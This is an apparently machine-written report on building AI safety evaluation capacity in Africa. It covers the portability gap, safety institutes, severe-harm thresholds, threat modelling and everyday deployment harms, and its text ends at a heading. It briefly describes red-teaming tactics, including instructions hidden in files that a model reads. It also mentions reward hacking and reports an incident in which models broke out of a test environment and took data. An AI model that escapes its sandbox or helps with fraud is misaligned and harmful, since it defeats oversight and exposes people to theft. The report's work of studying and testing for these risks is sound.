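# Building AI evaluation capacity in Africa through dataset laws, safety institutes and exchange with developer countries

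## What AI evaluation is and what has been proposed for Africa

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of a model or AI system to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and what harm it may cause. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which uses to permit. Legislators have also begun to rely on them. California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish how they assess catastrophic capabilities, and New York requires them to describe their testing procedure in detail.

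Most of this testing happens in the few countries where companies build the models. People in African clinics, banks and ministries use the same models in other languages, often with unreliable electricity and few specialists. A system that did well in its tests may behave differently there, or the same behaviour may do more damage. The portability gap is the difference between a system's test results where it was developed and what happens where it is used. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (February 2026), argue that this gap can leave routes to severe harm untested, and they urge African policymakers to build their own evaluation capacity.

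### A phishing request in Kiswahili

An AI evaluation might test whether a model will help a user write a phishing message in Kiswahili that tricks people into handing over their bank passwords. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that put similar requests to two models. Public testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission took part. Kenyan researchers wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation.

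The models worked as agents, meaning they could call software tools to take actions as well as answer. Each received a task and a set of simulated tools, so no real messages went out and no real money moved. The testers recorded the model's reasoning, each tool call and the final reply. Human annotators then marked each record as a pass or a fail. For an openly malicious request, only an outright refusal counted as a pass, so even partial help was a fail.

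In Kiswahili, the larger model refused 39% of 64 openly malicious fraud requests and the smaller one refused 19%. These rates are low, but they need careful reading because the exercise covered only 156 tasks per language, each model ran once, and the organisers were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking models. Overall pass rates were only slightly higher in English than in Kiswahili, so the scores alone do not indicate a language problem.

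A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Every model is tested on the same items, so their scores can be compared. However, developers can train on public items, deliberately or not, so some testers keep a held-out test set that they never release. The organisers took most of their tasks from public English-language benchmarks, rewrote "how can I do this" questions as instructions to do it, and translated the tasks.

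Red teaming is a less orderly method in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. If the model refuses the phishing request, a red teamer might present it as a lesson in spotting scams, switch between Kiswahili and English halfway through, or hide the instruction in a file that the model will open during a harmless task. The joint exercise included prepared attacks of this last kind. On 13 such fraud tasks in Kiswahili, the larger model passed every time and the smaller one never did.

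Scoring hundreds of answers by hand takes people and time, so testers often use another AI model as an automated judge. Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human annotators. On the Kiswahili tasks, the judges disagreed with the humans in about 40% of cases. One judge came from a developer that promises support only for English. Across languages, the judges tended to be too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as benign.

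All this measures propensity, or what a model tends to do when asked. Ireri and colleagues distinguish it from capability, such as whether the model could write a convincing phishing message at all, and from control, which is whether safeguards hold when a model actively works against them. They also separate tests of a model's output from tests of its effect on people. For example, a fluent phishing message might not convince any Kenyan bank customers, while a clumsy one might.

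What a tester can learn about a model also depends on access. With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its internal workings. This is enough to count refusals, but much less useful for finding out why the model refused or whether it has a weakness that none of the prompts triggered. To investigate those questions, testers want the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and a view of its internal activity as it runs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that black-box access is insufficient for many rigorous audits, though it adds that this depends on the property being tested.

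Some developers publish their models' weights, so evaluators can test these models without asking permission, but they still have to pay for the hardware. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a machine that can run a mid-size open model costs $4,500 to $9,000, and that a second-hand cluster for the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more.

### What AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI and advises government. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, after which the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up institutes. Several have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. The British institute concentrates on cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal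 misuse and autonomous systems. It also provides free software, Inspect, that others can use to build and repeat tests. An international network links the institutes, and the Kiswahili exercise was one of its joint tests. Kenya's institute, the only African member, has a team and a mandate but, as far as Adan and colleagues could establish, no computing power of its own.

Most AI safety institutes have no enforcement powers. Governments created them quickly, as technical offices inside ministries, standards agencies and research centres. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the bloc's AI Act. At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks, but that commitment gives no institute the right to inspect their models.

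An institute without legal powers can therefore test only what a developer allows. For a closed model, the company decides who gets access, when, and whether they see more than its outputs. Outsiders who test a model without an agreement may lose their accounts or receive legal threats. Adan and colleagues found no African benchmarking project with documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to a version from before its release. These projects produced their findings after the company had decided to release the model.

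A developer country, one where companies build frontier models, has an advantage over other countries because its laws apply to those companies. Even if its institute has only an advisory role, the companies know that its government can legislate. An African institute that asks for the same access has much less to bargain with.

### The recommendation of February 2026

Ireri and colleagues devote most of their paper to finding and modelling severe risks, which they define as material risks from frontier AI of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or of causing losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. At the end, they recommend that developers adopt thresholds for economic harm that make sense for small economies, test under conditions typical of poorer countries, and offer African researchers computing grants, model access and mentoring. They also recommend that African governments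 write safety evaluation requirements into their AI strategies and laws.

A further one-sentence recommendation is that African policymakers invest in local evaluation capacity in three ways. The first is "enacting legislation supporting the development of local datasets", which could be used to build African tests. The second is funding "African AI safety research institutions". The third is exchanging knowledge between national AI safety bodies and "their counterparts in developer jurisdictions", meaning the institutes of developer countries.

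Ireri and colleagues give no design for this proposal. They do not say whether a dataset law should open government records, fund new data collection or settle who owns recordings of people's speech. They also do not specify a budget, a type of institution or what the two sides would exchange. Their chapter on practicalities helps a little, but its advice is for researchers. They suggest sharing computing clusters, applying for grants from AI companies, screening with small models before paying for large ones, and using frontier models to generate artificial scenarios where local data are missing. Legislators should also note the chapter's warning that collecting and checking local data takes time, and that the results may arrive too late to inform a decision about deployment.

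This is normal for a research paper mainly about something else, but it means the detail has to come from other proposals and from what governments and institutes have already tried.

### Where African governments stand

A table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, current to April 2026, lists 17 African countries with a national AI strategy, less than a third of the continent's 54 states. The table also lists one of the 17, Lesotho, as still drafting, so the correct figure may be 16. The OECD dates eight of the strategies to 2023 or earlier, which means the number has roughly doubled since then. Counts vary with the definition. The Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that only six countries had a standalone strategy in July 2024.

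A country can have an AI strategy without being able to test AI systems. According to iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026), none of the bodies proposed in Zimbabwe's strategy was yet operating in May 2026. South Africa had withdrawn its draft policy in April, after it emerged that AI had generated some of its academic and legal references.

Segun and colleagues looked for activity rather than documents, and reported in August 2025 that only 26.8% of the states measured showed anything concrete on safety, accuracy or reliability. A University of Cape Town summary of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* names five states with meaningful activity on AI safety: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Morocco and South Africa are not among the OECD's adopters, so a country can evidently work on AI safety without having adopted a strategy.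 Segun and colleagues also wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. Kenya's was by then taking part in joint tests, so the distinction between an institute and a team with that name is not sharp.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, is the reference point at continental level. The eleventh of its fifteen action areas provides for technical standards to ensure the safety and security of AI systems across the continent. The strategy also calls on the African Union Commission to host an annual conference on AI safety and security, and to establish an expert group on AI's implications for peace and security. Other provisions include a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and support for independent national institutions that would oversee the use of AI and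 offer redress.

The strategy's idea of a safe system is close to cybersecurity: unauthorised people cannot get in, data do not leak, and operators spot and contain any breach. Its list of threats is broader and includes fraud, scams and impersonation, so it would cover the phishing request. Its modest provisions on testing cover tools for assessing the impact of AI systems, and incentives for citizens who look for bias and other high-risk faults through contests and red teaming. Member states are mainly responsible for carrying out the strategy.

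By late 2026 parts of this existed, mostly in early form.

- **Technical standards.** In February 2026 the roadmap of a forum in Nairobi still listed continental safety standards among the things to establish, as Panapress' *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Maps Africa's Path to Millions of AI-Driven Jobs* (2026) recorded. On 7 September the Commission signed an agreement with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, that covers AI, cybersecurity and technical standards, according to an opinion piece in iAfrica. An agreement to work on standards is some way from a standard against which anyone could test a model.
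- **Expert group.** An AU Advisory Group on AI, Peace and Security has at least a name and political backing. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired a ministerial meeting in April and asked African states to support it as a new initiative. Its subject is conflict and security, not model testing.
- **Annual conference.** In August 2025, a year after the strategy, Segun and colleagues were still proposing an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, which suggests that none was running. Whether one has met since is unclear.

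The first phase of implementation ends with 2026, and a midterm review follows in 2027.

### Four views and their authors

People who agree that African countries need some capacity to evaluate AI systems disagree about its purpose. Ireri and colleagues want tests for severe harm under African conditions, where a failure in one weak system can spread to others. Segun and colleagues start from everyday harms, such as surveillance, disinformation and lost work, and from the rights of the people most exposed to them. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in tests achieves little unless African institutions also control how the tests are designed and run. Those who put adoption first expect African countries to lose more by delaying it than by relying on tests made abroad.

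The three research papers share authors, so they are less independent than they look. Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock co-wrote both the paper on severe harm and the one by Segun and colleagues. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, the first two names on the paper about control, also co-wrote the Segun paper. Kasaon and Michael Michie, another of Ireri's co-authors, also contributed to the joint exercise with the Kiswahili tasks.

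Six of the nine people who wrote the February 2026 paper have an interest in its recommendations. They work at the ILINA Program, at the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, or at both, and the paper asks governments to fund research institutions of this kind. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the agreement among these papers that African institutions need more money is closer to one opinion than to three. The test results are better evidence because other testers can repeat the work.

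## The view that tests should look for severe harm under African conditions

Ireri and colleagues attribute the portability gap to test designers assuming steady electricity, enough trained staff, and institutions that step in when something goes wrong. They argue that where these are missing, a model that passed its tests can still contribute to thousands of deaths.

They name two mistakes behind this. The framing trap is to test only a model's output and leave out the people, equipment and institutions around it. A tester might confirm that a model gives sound advice on treating cholera without checking whether the clinic has clean water. The portability trap is to assume that a result from one setting holds in another. Selbst, Boyd and colleagues coined both terms in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). The first mistake makes the second more likely, because testers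 who ignored the original setting cannot tell whether a new one would change the result.

### Scarce and interdependent infrastructure

Some infrastructure is critical in itself because people suffer directly when it stops working, as with a power grid or an emergency ward. Infrastructure can also be critical because other systems depend on it. When the power fails, so do the water pumps, mobile masts and vaccine fridges that run on it. Ireri and colleagues call these inherent and external criticality, and argue that many African systems have both kinds and little spare capacity. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

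Suppose that a model advising nurses sometimes mistakes the early signs of a haemorrhagic fever for malaria, and does so no more often in rural clinics than in well-equipped hospitals. In the hospital, a doctor or a laboratory would probably correct the error within hours. In the clinic, the power may be off, the nearest laboratory a day away and the nurse alone, so the same error sends a contagious patient home. If hundreds of clinics use the model, the error can occur in all of them, and an outbreak can grow before anyone notices.

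In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to make up for the shortage of health workers. That shortage is a good reason to use AI, but it also leaves fewer people to catch the AI's mistakes.

One could object that African doctors also learn from research done mostly on other continents. Ireri and colleagues answer that doctors adjust to their patients through years of practice, whereas a model may not adjust unless someone trains and tests it to do so. Their answer is fair, though a developer can narrow the difference by giving a model local treatment guidelines.

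### What counts as a severe risk

Ireri and colleagues propose a taxonomy with three parts: a threshold for the outcome, a pathway to it, and two features that separate severe AI risks from other risks.

For loss of life, the main threshold is the death or grave injury of thousands of people over a period of months. A second threshold is hundreds of victims within weeks. The numbers come from recent mass violence in Africa. In Côte d'Ivoire, at least 3,000 people died in the five months after the 2010 election, which meets the main threshold. Attackers in the Ethiopian town of Axum killed hundreds of civilians in about a day in November 2020, which meets only the second. But the final definition that the paper recommends to evaluators mentions only "thousands of people", so anyone who copies it would leave out a massacre like the one in Axum. The threshold for lives also does not vary with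 population, although São Tomé and Príncipe has fewer than 250,000 people and Nigeria has more than 200 million.

A pathway consists of a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and an exposure (the extent to which people and systems are in its way). Ireri and colleagues illustrate this with the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The hazard was the same everywhere and the methods were much the same, but the campaign succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where health services were weaker and more people were at risk.

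Amplification, the first mark, means that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. A model that raised a conflict's death toll from 500 to 5,000 would meet this condition, but one that raised it from 5,000 to 8,000 would not, because the conflict would have crossed the threshold anyway. Ireri and colleagues defend this strictness as a practical way to concentrate scarce resources where AI is the core of the problem.

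The other mark of severe harm is that it is sudden. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would count as a social effect of AI, which calls for other methods of study. Ireri and colleagues assume, without defending the point at length, that societies cope more easily with slow harm.

### Incitement by radio and text message

One of the paper's pathways involves places where few people have internet access. Ireri and colleagues describe it partly in their advice on poor connectivity and partly in their advice on conflict zones.

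The hazard is someone who wants violence, such as an armed group that uses a frontier model to write messages urging one community to attack another. The model can write many such messages and tailor each one to the grievances of a particular district. The group then spreads them by local radio or text message, and people pass them on by word of mouth. The vulnerability is that few listeners can check the claims, fact-checkers are scarce, and the authorities are too weak to intervene. Everyone within reach of the broadcasts is exposed, including people who have never used AI, so a developer who estimated the risk from the number of users in the district would wrongly put it close to zero.

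If the attacks killed thousands within months, or hundreds within weeks, they would reach the threshold for lives. They would also count as sudden, since violence of this kind can spread in days. Amplification is much harder to establish. All the killings from which Ireri and colleagues derive their threshold took place between 2010 and 2020, before frontier models could have contributed, and people have always managed to incite violence without them. An evaluator would have to show that the model adds something decisive, such as messages that are more numerous, more persuasive or in more languages.

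This suggests a test in two parts. Testers would first ask the model for messages aimed at specific ethnic or political divisions and record whether it refuses. If it complies, local readers would compare its messages with messages people wrote unaided. Foreign testers with a good translator could run the first part, but only people who know the district can tell which phrases would be dangerous there. Nobody can ethically test whether the messages would lead to killing, so the last step of the pathway would remain a judgement.

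### The 5% threshold in practice

Ireri and colleagues differ most from AI companies in how they measure economic harm. Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) and the 2025 version of OpenAI's set the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of annual output in the United Kingdom, which could cover it with reserves and borrowing. In Kenya, it would be about 150% of annual output and twenty times the country's foreign reserves. Ireri and colleagues expect this would risk currency collapse and decades of dependence on international rescue loans.

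This is why they set their own threshold at 5% of a country's GDP. They think a country would probably recover from such a loss, but still consider it large enough to be called severe. They accept that the exact figure is debatable.

The table applies the threshold to four economies. The GDP figures for São Tomé and the United Kingdom come from Ireri and colleagues. The other two are 2026 projections by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as reported in allAfrica's *Ghana Set to Overtake Ethiopia As Africa's Eighth-Largest Economy* (2026) and Okebiorun's *Nigeria remains Africa’s third-largest economy at $386.7 billion in latest rankings* (2026).

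| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $0.82 billion | $41 million | 122% | about 24,000% |
| Ghana | $128.6 billion | $6.4 billion | 0.8% | 155% |
| South Africa | $489.1 billion | $24.5 billion | 0.2% | 41% |
| United Kingdom | $3,600 billion | $180 billion | 0.03% | 6% |

For the United Kingdom, 5% of GDP is nearly the same as the companies' threshold. In effect, the proposal takes a figure that suits an economy of that size and scales it down for smaller ones.

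The complaint against the companies is strong. A loss of $200 billion is more than a year's output in every African country except South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria and Algeria, so a purely economic disaster in any of the other fifty could hardly reach that level. But both companies also count thousands of deaths, so their frameworks would still cover a disaster that killed on that scale. They also count damage wherever it occurs. A model that could paralyse British banks would cross their threshold, and the same test would reveal a danger to Kenyan banks. The companies may still miss weaker capabilities that could not do $200 billion of damage anywhere but could cost Ghana $6 billion.

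The complaint is much weaker against American state laws. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. New York's RAISE Act also uses $1 billion, but sets the minimum number of victims at one hundred. A $2 billion loss in Ghana could therefore count as a catastrophe under California's law while falling well short of the 5% of GDP that Ireri and colleagues propose as the threshold for Africa. The two thresholds are equal for a country with a GDP of $20 billion. Roughly half of Africa's economies are smaller than that, and the 5% rule protects them more, since a country like São Tomé could lose a whole year's output without reaching $1 billion.

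A government that adopted the 5% rule instead of California's would thus look for fewer disasters if its economy were large, and it would set a far higher bar for deaths. Using the lower of 5% of GDP and $1 billion would avoid the first problem. In any economy, the 5% rule has one advantage over California's because it covers economic loss in general. A currency crisis, for example, might do enormous harm without damaging any property.

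GDP is also an awkward basis for the threshold. UNECA (2026), the UN's economic commission for Africa, documents differences between the GDP figures that national offices and international bodies publish for the same countries. The World Bank (2026) noted that statisticians in Guinea, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal updated their methods in 2025 and arrived at higher totals. Such a revision raises the threshold even though the country cannot bear more harm than before. For Kenya, the GDP figure of $130 billion in the February paper gives a threshold of $6.5 billion, while the IMF estimate of $147 billion that allAfrica reported in May gives $7.4 billion.

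Exchange rates can also distort comparisons between a loss and GDP. The IMF projects that Ethiopia's economy will grow by 9.2% this year, but a devaluation has shrunk it in dollars. Evaluators can avoid this distortion by measuring both the loss and GDP in local currency.

These errors are small compared with the gap between $1 billion and $200 billion. A more serious weakness is that the threshold applies to one country at a time. A failure that cost ten neighbouring countries 4% of GDP each would not count, nor would one that ruined a single Nigerian state at a cost below $19 billion. This is an odd omission because the argument is about failures that spread from one system to the next.

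### Four ways to model a threat

Before evaluators can write a test, they need a threat model, a structured account of who or what might cause the harm and how. Threat modelling developed in and around the American and British militaries during the Second World War, when planners tried to predict what the enemy would do. The usual methods require data, specialists or working institutions, all of which may be scarce. Ireri and colleagues adapt four of these methods.

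In **reference class forecasting**, the forecaster picks a set of similar past events, looks at how they usually turned out, and then adjusts for whatever is new about AI. For the incitement pathway, the set might contain cases where a new technology spread inflammatory messages faster than the authorities could respond, possibly including Myanmar. The share of Myanmar's people online rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, recount how hate speech on the new platforms worsened ethnic violence. Where African records are thin, forecasters can scale data from comparable cases. The method works poorly when a system does something without precedent.

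**Structured expert elicitation** uses expert judgement where data is missing. Experts estimate how likely an event is and state how unsure they are. The organisers ask them questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Ireri and colleagues would divide the work. AI specialists, many of them Western, would estimate what models will be able to do. African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate what those capabilities could lead to in their own countries, including how many groups might try to misuse a model and who could stop them. This division suits countries where hardly anyone knows both subjects. The outcome depends heavily on who counts as an expert, and a bad estimate from either group spoils the combined result.

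In **scenario planning**, planners describe several plausible futures instead of a single forecast and check whether a proposed response would work in each. For example, a plan to counter incitement with online fact-checks fails in any future where the messages arrive by radio. Adapting the method for Africa means tracing such indirect routes in workshops with local communities. These workshops need neither an internet connection nor much data. The method gives no probabilities and is poorly suited to slow decline.

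**System-theoretic process analysis** comes from safety engineering. Analysts treat an accident as a loss of control and look beyond broken parts for its causes. They define the hazards, diagram the control loops among people, software, sensors and machines, identify unsafe actions, and ask why each might occur. In a disease warning system, software might flag an unusual cluster of cases for an official to confirm before a medical team responds. A power cut could stop the software from sending the alert, or a lost connection could keep it from reaching the official.

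Ireri and colleagues add the state to the diagram for countries with weak administrations. Analysts ask whether the regulator can enforce its rules and whether agencies work together, then discount each safeguard by the chance that nobody acts on it. If a ministry follows up one alert in three, a safeguard that depends on the ministry should count for about a third of its full value. This often leads to designs that stay safe without human help. But the analysis takes many hours from people who know the system well, and weak states are least able to spare them.

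For countries at war, the paper recommends a combination of techniques called hybrid threat modelling, citing an article on a software security training site. For organisations with little money, it recommends reference class forecasting and scenario planning, which it says can be done "at minimal cost without scientific rigor". A small institute may have no choice, but every later step depends on having picked the right threat, so saving money at this stage could lead it to spend the rest of its budget on the wrong one.

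### Misalignment in Africa and elsewhere

In the incitement case, people do the harm with a model's help, whereas in misalignment the system itself pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues examine three places where misalignment can start and conclude that it has no distinctively African form.

One possible cause of severe harm is the training process, which adjusts a model until it scores well on some measure. Under strong pressure to score well, a model may learn to exploit flaws in the measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The mathematics is the same in every country. Another possible cause is the model's design, since a model may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. African developers use the same designs as everyone else, so their models have the same weakness.

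The third is data, and Africa does differ in its languages, preferences and circumstances. Ireri and colleagues argue that African data nevertheless fall within the common range of human behaviour. Using a model in conditions that differ from its training data exposes faults it already had. For example, a model might follow its safety rules in English but not in a language it handles poorly, because it never learned to apply the rules generally.

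An incident in July 2026 fits this account. While working on a difficult cybersecurity task, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and took data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although the setting was not African, Joe Ageyo, editor-in-chief of the Nation Media Group, drew a lesson for the continent in *When artificial intelligence models begin to ‘steal’, Africa must pause and think*. He argues that countries relying on foreign models also import weaknesses that the makers have not disclosed and safety assumptions that others have chosen. He wants African countries to be able to test the makers' claims.

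If the faults are universal, however, testers in London or San Francisco could in principle find them, which narrows the case for separate African tests. There are still two reasons to test under African conditions, with advice from people who know those conditions. A fault that hardly ever appears in English may appear often in another language, and no one can work out how often from a general theory. The same fault may also do more damage where fewer people can catch it. But neither reason requires an African institution to run the test. And since finding a universal fault benefits everyone who uses the model, it is not obvious that African taxpayers should pay for the search.

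The case for African expertise is stronger for misuse than for misalignment, because the danger from incitement depends on local grievances and local media.

### The earlier argument for paying attention

The February 2026 paper builds on earlier work by Cecil Abungu, one of its lead authors. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argued that Global South countries can influence how the world governs catastrophic AI risk. The 2024 paper on highly capable AI explained why they should want to. Abungu and colleagues used the term "highly capable AI" for systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years.

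They listed six dangers. Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour, on which many poorer countries have built their exports. AI could make armed conflict deadlier and authoritarian rule more durable. It could manipulate people on a new scale and deepen the dominance of Western culture. Systems that do not share human values could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction.

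The most concrete argument concerns armed conflict. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Critics have replied that armed groups in poor countries lack the knowledge and computing power to use advanced AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues answer that these groups would not have to build the weapons themselves. Foreign governments already supply weapons to the parties they favour, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are accused of doing in Sudan. Groups can also adapt commercial drones or buy weapons from smugglers, and prices tend to fall.

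The evidence on manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues point to lower levels of schooling and to a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. Only one of those four countries is African, and trust in a technology does not show that it can manipulate people.

Most of these dangers would fail the conditions that Abungu and his co-authors set in 2026. The loss of export industries, cultural dominance and entrenched authoritarian rule would usually develop too slowly. Armed conflict and loss of control could qualify, as could manipulation if it ended in sudden violence. The later paper's conditions are therefore practical for evaluators to use, but they exclude much of what made the earlier paper worrying.

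### Pathways without measurements

The main objection to this view is that nobody has measured the risk. Ireri and colleagues ran no tests, and they cite no case in which a frontier model caused harm on this scale in Africa. Their figures on electricity and health workers describe conditions under which a failure would be dangerous, but they do not show how often models fail under those conditions. A sceptic can accept every figure and still believe that the risk is tiny, especially because each pathway has to include a step that only AI makes possible.

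Ireri and colleagues answer that present assurances of safety have the same gap, since a developer who declares a model safe has usually not measured what happens in a clinic without power either. Grey and Segerie, in a review of safety evaluation methods, ask how testers can be confident of having found the worst if they can explore only 0.001% of the possible interactions. Ireri and colleagues reply that testers cannot be confident, but that testing a wider range of conditions would at least give a better idea of how far to trust existing results. They present the taxonomy as a starting point and concede that working backwards from past disasters will miss new kinds of harm.

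This argument is a good reason to test for severe harm, since it would be perverse to wait for a disaster before doing so. It is a weaker guide to how much a government should spend or what it should test first. It also applies to any region with fragile infrastructure, as Ireri and colleagues acknowledge.

Fairly cheap experiments could strengthen the argument. Testers could give a clinical model cases with missing laboratory results, interrupt its connection, and count how many additional dangerous errors a nurse fails to catch. They could also measure whether writers produce more convincing incitement with a model than without one. Most failures measured so far involve African languages and are wrong answers or missed refusals, several steps short of the disasters in the taxonomy.

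## The view that tests should start from harm in everyday use

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that safety testing pays too little attention to wrong answers that can seriously harm a patient or a trader without causing anything close to a national disaster. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. The article followed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where the safety session dealt with making national rules compatible. In Orembo's view, the participants discussed this without first agreeing on what counts as a safety problem.

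Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or help someone plan a biological attack. Deployment risks depend on who uses the system, on whom, and under what institutions. They lead to deployment harm, such as exclusion from credit or a mistranslated diagnosis. Orembo argues that this explains the portability gap, because a model that passed every frontier test is used abroad among different people and institutions.

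The usual safety rules also depend on local institutions. A company's transparency report gives journalists, courts and regulators something to act on, but it may change nothing where courts are slow and the data protection authority has no staff. Ireri and colleagues make a similar point about electricity and health workers, but they focus on sudden harm to thousands of people. Orembo is also concerned with harm that builds up slowly, for example through repeated loan refusals.

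### A refused loan and a mistranslated prescription

Suppose a lender in Nairobi uses a model to predict which applicants will repay. The model was trained on records of past borrowers, most of whom had payslips and bank accounts. A woman who has sold vegetables for ten years and always pays her suppliers has no payslips or bank account, so she gets a low score and no loan. Nobody tells her why, and she has nowhere to appeal.

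The problem may not show up in the lender's own figures. Suppose 400 people with formal jobs and 600 informal workers apply for loans. The lender approves 300 of the first group and 120 of the second, and 95% of the borrowers repay. The model looks excellent, but the lender never learns whether the 480 informal workers it turned away would have repaid. An auditor could ask the lender to give small loans to 100 of them, chosen at random. If 85 repaid, the audit would show that the model had shut out many reliable borrowers. The lender might still lose money on the group because of the 15 defaults, so the audit would not settle whether it should lend to them.

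This example is invented, and the real evidence is limited. Segun and colleagues cite a warning by Salami (2024) that credit scoring could entrench exclusion if it ignores informal work. They also cite an anecdote about South African loan software that rejected more black women because earlier lending had left them out. Neither source measures how often such exclusion happens.

Orembo reports that a UN scientific panel highlighted machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. Suppose a nurse uses a translation tool to tell a patient how to take an antibiotic, and the developer tested the tool in several widely spoken languages but not in the patient's. The nurse cannot read the translation and the patient cannot read the original, so neither would notice if the tool made this mistake. An interpreter could catch it before it did harm, but without one the patient may leave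 the medicine untouched or take something dangerous.

Testers could ask clinicians who speak both languages to grade each translation by what would happen to a patient who followed it. The testers could then watch the tool in use and ask patients to explain the instructions in their own words. Translating the text back into English with the same tool would be cheaper, but the tool could turn a wrong word back into the right English one, which would hide the error.

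The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents fairly encouraging evidence on health tools in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical assistant that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found better outcomes with similar support in English. The panel's evidence on a tool in an African language therefore covers staff reactions but not outcomes.

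The two cases support Orembo to different degrees. The translation error is a fault in the model, and a competent test in the patient's language would probably catch it before release. Nobody could find the loan problem by examining the model alone, because it depends on who has records and what the lender does with a low score. But frontier testers do not set out to check loan software, which is usually a much simpler statistical model. Orembo's argument mainly criticises how governments and companies divide their attention, rather than the testers' results. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) supports that criticism with evidence that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, while few do so on benchmarks for responsible AI.

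### The risk map and its African incidents

Segun and colleagues sort the risks into three categories from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. In malicious use, someone intends harm. A malfunction is a technical failure, including bias. Systemic risks arise from AI's wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and pollution.

The clearest African case of malicious use comes from Ghana. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about the presidential election. There is little doubt that AI was involved, because OpenAI could see its own model's output. Segun and colleagues cite no evidence that the campaign changed any votes. They also claim that altered audio clips inflamed ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, but this claim is much weaker because the BBC article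 they cite is, judging by its title, about misinformation over academic qualifications.

Surveillance is better documented. Ugandan police said in 2020 that facial recognition had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, though this figure does not separate out mistaken or political arrests. In March 2026, the Institute of Development Studies published a broader study of "smart city" surveillance in 11 African countries, edited by Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts. According to Shinn's (2026) summary, the study found that the systems intimidate citizens and journalists, and that there is little evidence that they reduce overall crime. According to CMS, the researchers also found cameras in parts of Mozambique where the political opposition is concentrated.

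These systems can do harm by working well. A more accurate camera would make fewer false matches, but it would also help a government find its critics. A test that rewards accuracy would therefore give the more dangerous system a higher score.

Segun and colleagues rely heavily on content moderation for their examples of malfunctions. In 2020, Meta's algorithms in the Middle East and North Africa were wrong in 77% of the cases they flagged. During the war in Tigray, the company's moderation missed hate speech and violent content. A single global error rate would hide both the excessive removals in the first case and the missed content in the second.

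The systemic category has the fewest measured cases. An industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya, and outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy, so automation could cost both countries a great deal. The telecom company MTN has introduced a chatbot to answer customers' questions, but Segun and colleagues do not say how many call-centre workers lost their jobs. They also mention the 15,000 tons of electronic waste that reach the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, but do not estimate how much of it comes from AI.

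Many of the best-documented incidents involve cameras and social media algorithms. This fits the argument that frontier tests miss much of the harm people already experience. It also means that better chatbot tests would not have prevented the harm in those incidents.

### From human rights to questions for testers

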